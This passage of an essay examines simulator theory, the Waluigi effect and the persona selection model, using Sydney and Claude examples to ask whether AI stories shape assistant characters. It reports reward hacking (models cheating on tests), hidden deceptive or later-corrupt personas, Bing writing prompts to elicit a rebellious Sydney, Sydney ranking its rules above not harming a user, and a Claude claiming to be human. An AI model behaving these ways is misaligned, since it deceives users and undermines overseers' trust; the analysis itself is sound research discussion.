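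Janus introduced the case with the word "imagine" and named no model that had done this. Other accounts of Sydney's influence are also anecdotal. A commenter on Nardo's post reported that Bing, after reading about the Waluigi effect, could write prompts for bringing out a rebellious Sydney. Bing had presumably found the description in a search, so this needn't have involved training. A proper test would compare base models trained on similar text from before and after February 2023. The experimenter would give each model the opening of a conversation with an unnamed chatbot and count how often the chatbot called itself Sydney or repeated Sydney's characteristic phrases. To test whether the Sydney transcripts caused any difference, the experimenter would also train two models on the same later text, with the transcripts removed from one copy.

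There is better evidence that models associate their assistant with earlier chatbots in general. Marks and colleagues cite research which found that patterns of activity related to Amazon's Alexa and to computer-controlled video game characters often appear when Claude answers a user. The model seems to represent the assistant partly as one of an existing class of talking machines.

### The persona selection model

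Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have developed these ideas into the most developed successor to simulator theory. They claim no originality and list Janus and nostalgebraist among their predecessors. In their persona selection model, assistant training refines one of the characters learned in pre-training, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question.

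This explains why a model fine-tuned on old-fashioned bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true when people used those names. It also explains the behavior of a model trained on repeated statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no German answers. A description of an AI can therefore be enough to change how a model behaves in that role, which must be true if inverted characters come from stories about AI.

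Marks and colleagues also point to assistants describing themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The claim had no value to the business, but a human shopkeeper might say something like it. Many of the network's internal patterns that represent the Assistant also represent people and fictional characters in the pre-training text. The axis that Lu and colleagues found in base models is part of this evidence.

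Janus's essay was about base models, which have no default character. Marks and colleagues write about finished chatbots, which nearly always produce the same character, and they think it makes sense to reason about that character's beliefs and preferences as one would about a person's. They also accept that later training may change the simulator itself, for instance by adding a filter that blocks certain text whichever character is speaking.

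Marks and colleagues' theory contains something close to the Waluigi effect. If a developer trains an assistant to deny having emotions, the model may infer that the Assistant has them and is lying, perhaps under pressure. Training it to claim ignorance of its system prompt could make it more dishonest in general, so they recommend having it say that it can't reveal the prompt. In both cases the hidden character comes from a specific falsehood that the training requires. An honest description of a kind assistant would not have this effect. These are predictions, and Marks and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of training.

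They also describe a possibility that fits Nardo's argument about plots better than a lying assistant does. The model might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is sincere now but becomes corrupt later, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. Examining the Assistant's present thoughts would not reveal this, because the change would be part of the plot.

Some behaviour doesn't look like any character's. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant but wasn't capable enough to do it well. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour counts only as a poor portrayal, the theory's failed predictions can be explained away. Nardo's explanation of the failed jailbreak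 has the same problem.

### Whether heavy training leaves a character behind

Evan Hubinger agreed with most of *the void*, but not with the concern that writing about dangerous AI helps to produce it. His deliberately simple model has one good persona and one bad one. Discussion of AI risk in the pre-training text might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, but later training shifts them far more. Suppose, for example, that the two start with equal weight and the discussion moves the odds two bits towards the bad persona, to 4 to 1. If later training then moves the odds 20 bits towards the good one, the good persona ends up ahead by about 262,000 to 1.

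But training supplies those 20 bits only if the two personas behave differently during it. If the bad one gives the same answers as the good one in every training conversation, like the Bob who secretly loves croissants, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Pre-training text should therefore matter most for behaviour that later training seldom touches. Tice and colleagues' results fit this. The safety examples in their assistant training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while their test covered deception and power-seeking, and the effect of the pre-training text on that test survived the assistant training.

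Vivek Hebbar doubted that training is Bayesian enough for such arguments to work, and thought that the pressure of later training at most halved the worry. Jan Kulveit feared that this pressure might make a bad character permanent, such as a persona that lives under Orwellian surveillance and is fluent in doublethink. Marks himself had been sceptical in a comment under the same essay. In 2025 he argued that good stories would not help much if developers then rewarded bad conduct by mistake, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

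His example is the best starting point for the view that reinforcement learning creates dispositions no story explains. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them because cheating works, whether or not its training text describes cheating. Networks that start from random parameters have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. They pursue a goal effectively but have no character. As companies do more of this kind of training, stories could account for less of a model's behaviour.

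Finished models also show some behaviour that pure simulation doesn't predict. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the text just before the result and had the model continue as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances, as a neutral simulator should.

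The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into the model's portrayal of other people, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the test can distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the preference was for harmless work. This is a problem for a strict reading of simulator theory, but it doesn't support the idea of a hidden waluigi.

Researchers have also looked for patterns of activity that exist only after assistant training. They have found some, often related to refusals or to questions about the model's feelings, but in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher, because current methods may miss patterns that are new and hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues' impression is that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when assistant training grew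 substantially. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, however, nostalgebraist writes that assistants seem to be losing coherence as characters even as their abilities improve. If that is right, either more examples of assistants have not produced the deep basin that the 2023 commenter expected, or reinforcement learning has been wearing it away.

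### Sydney as a character from fiction

Sydney couldn't have learned its manner from coverage of itself, except through web searches, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022. The text available by then contained few conversations with capable chatbots but decades of stories about machines that want to be free, alive or human. Sydney told Roose that it wanted to be all three. No rater would have rewarded a search engine for wanting to be human, so the wish probably came from these stories, alone or combined with Roose's questions. This supports simulator theory, which holds that the model fills out a thinly described character from the texts it was trained on.

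Stories about AI give much less support to a law of inversion, because their famous bad machines are seldom the opposites of good assistants. HAL kills the crew to protect its mission, and the paperclip maker follows a harmless instruction to make paperclips until nothing else is left. When Sydney told von Hagen that its rules mattered more than not harming him, it resembled these machines more than it resembled Nardo's secret rebel.

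The two explanations predict different outcomes if Microsoft had instead prompted for a gloomy and laconic search engine. If Sydney was a stock character, the same questioning should still have led to talk of freedom and being alive. It should have brought out a cheerful, talkative character if Sydney was the inversion of its instructions.
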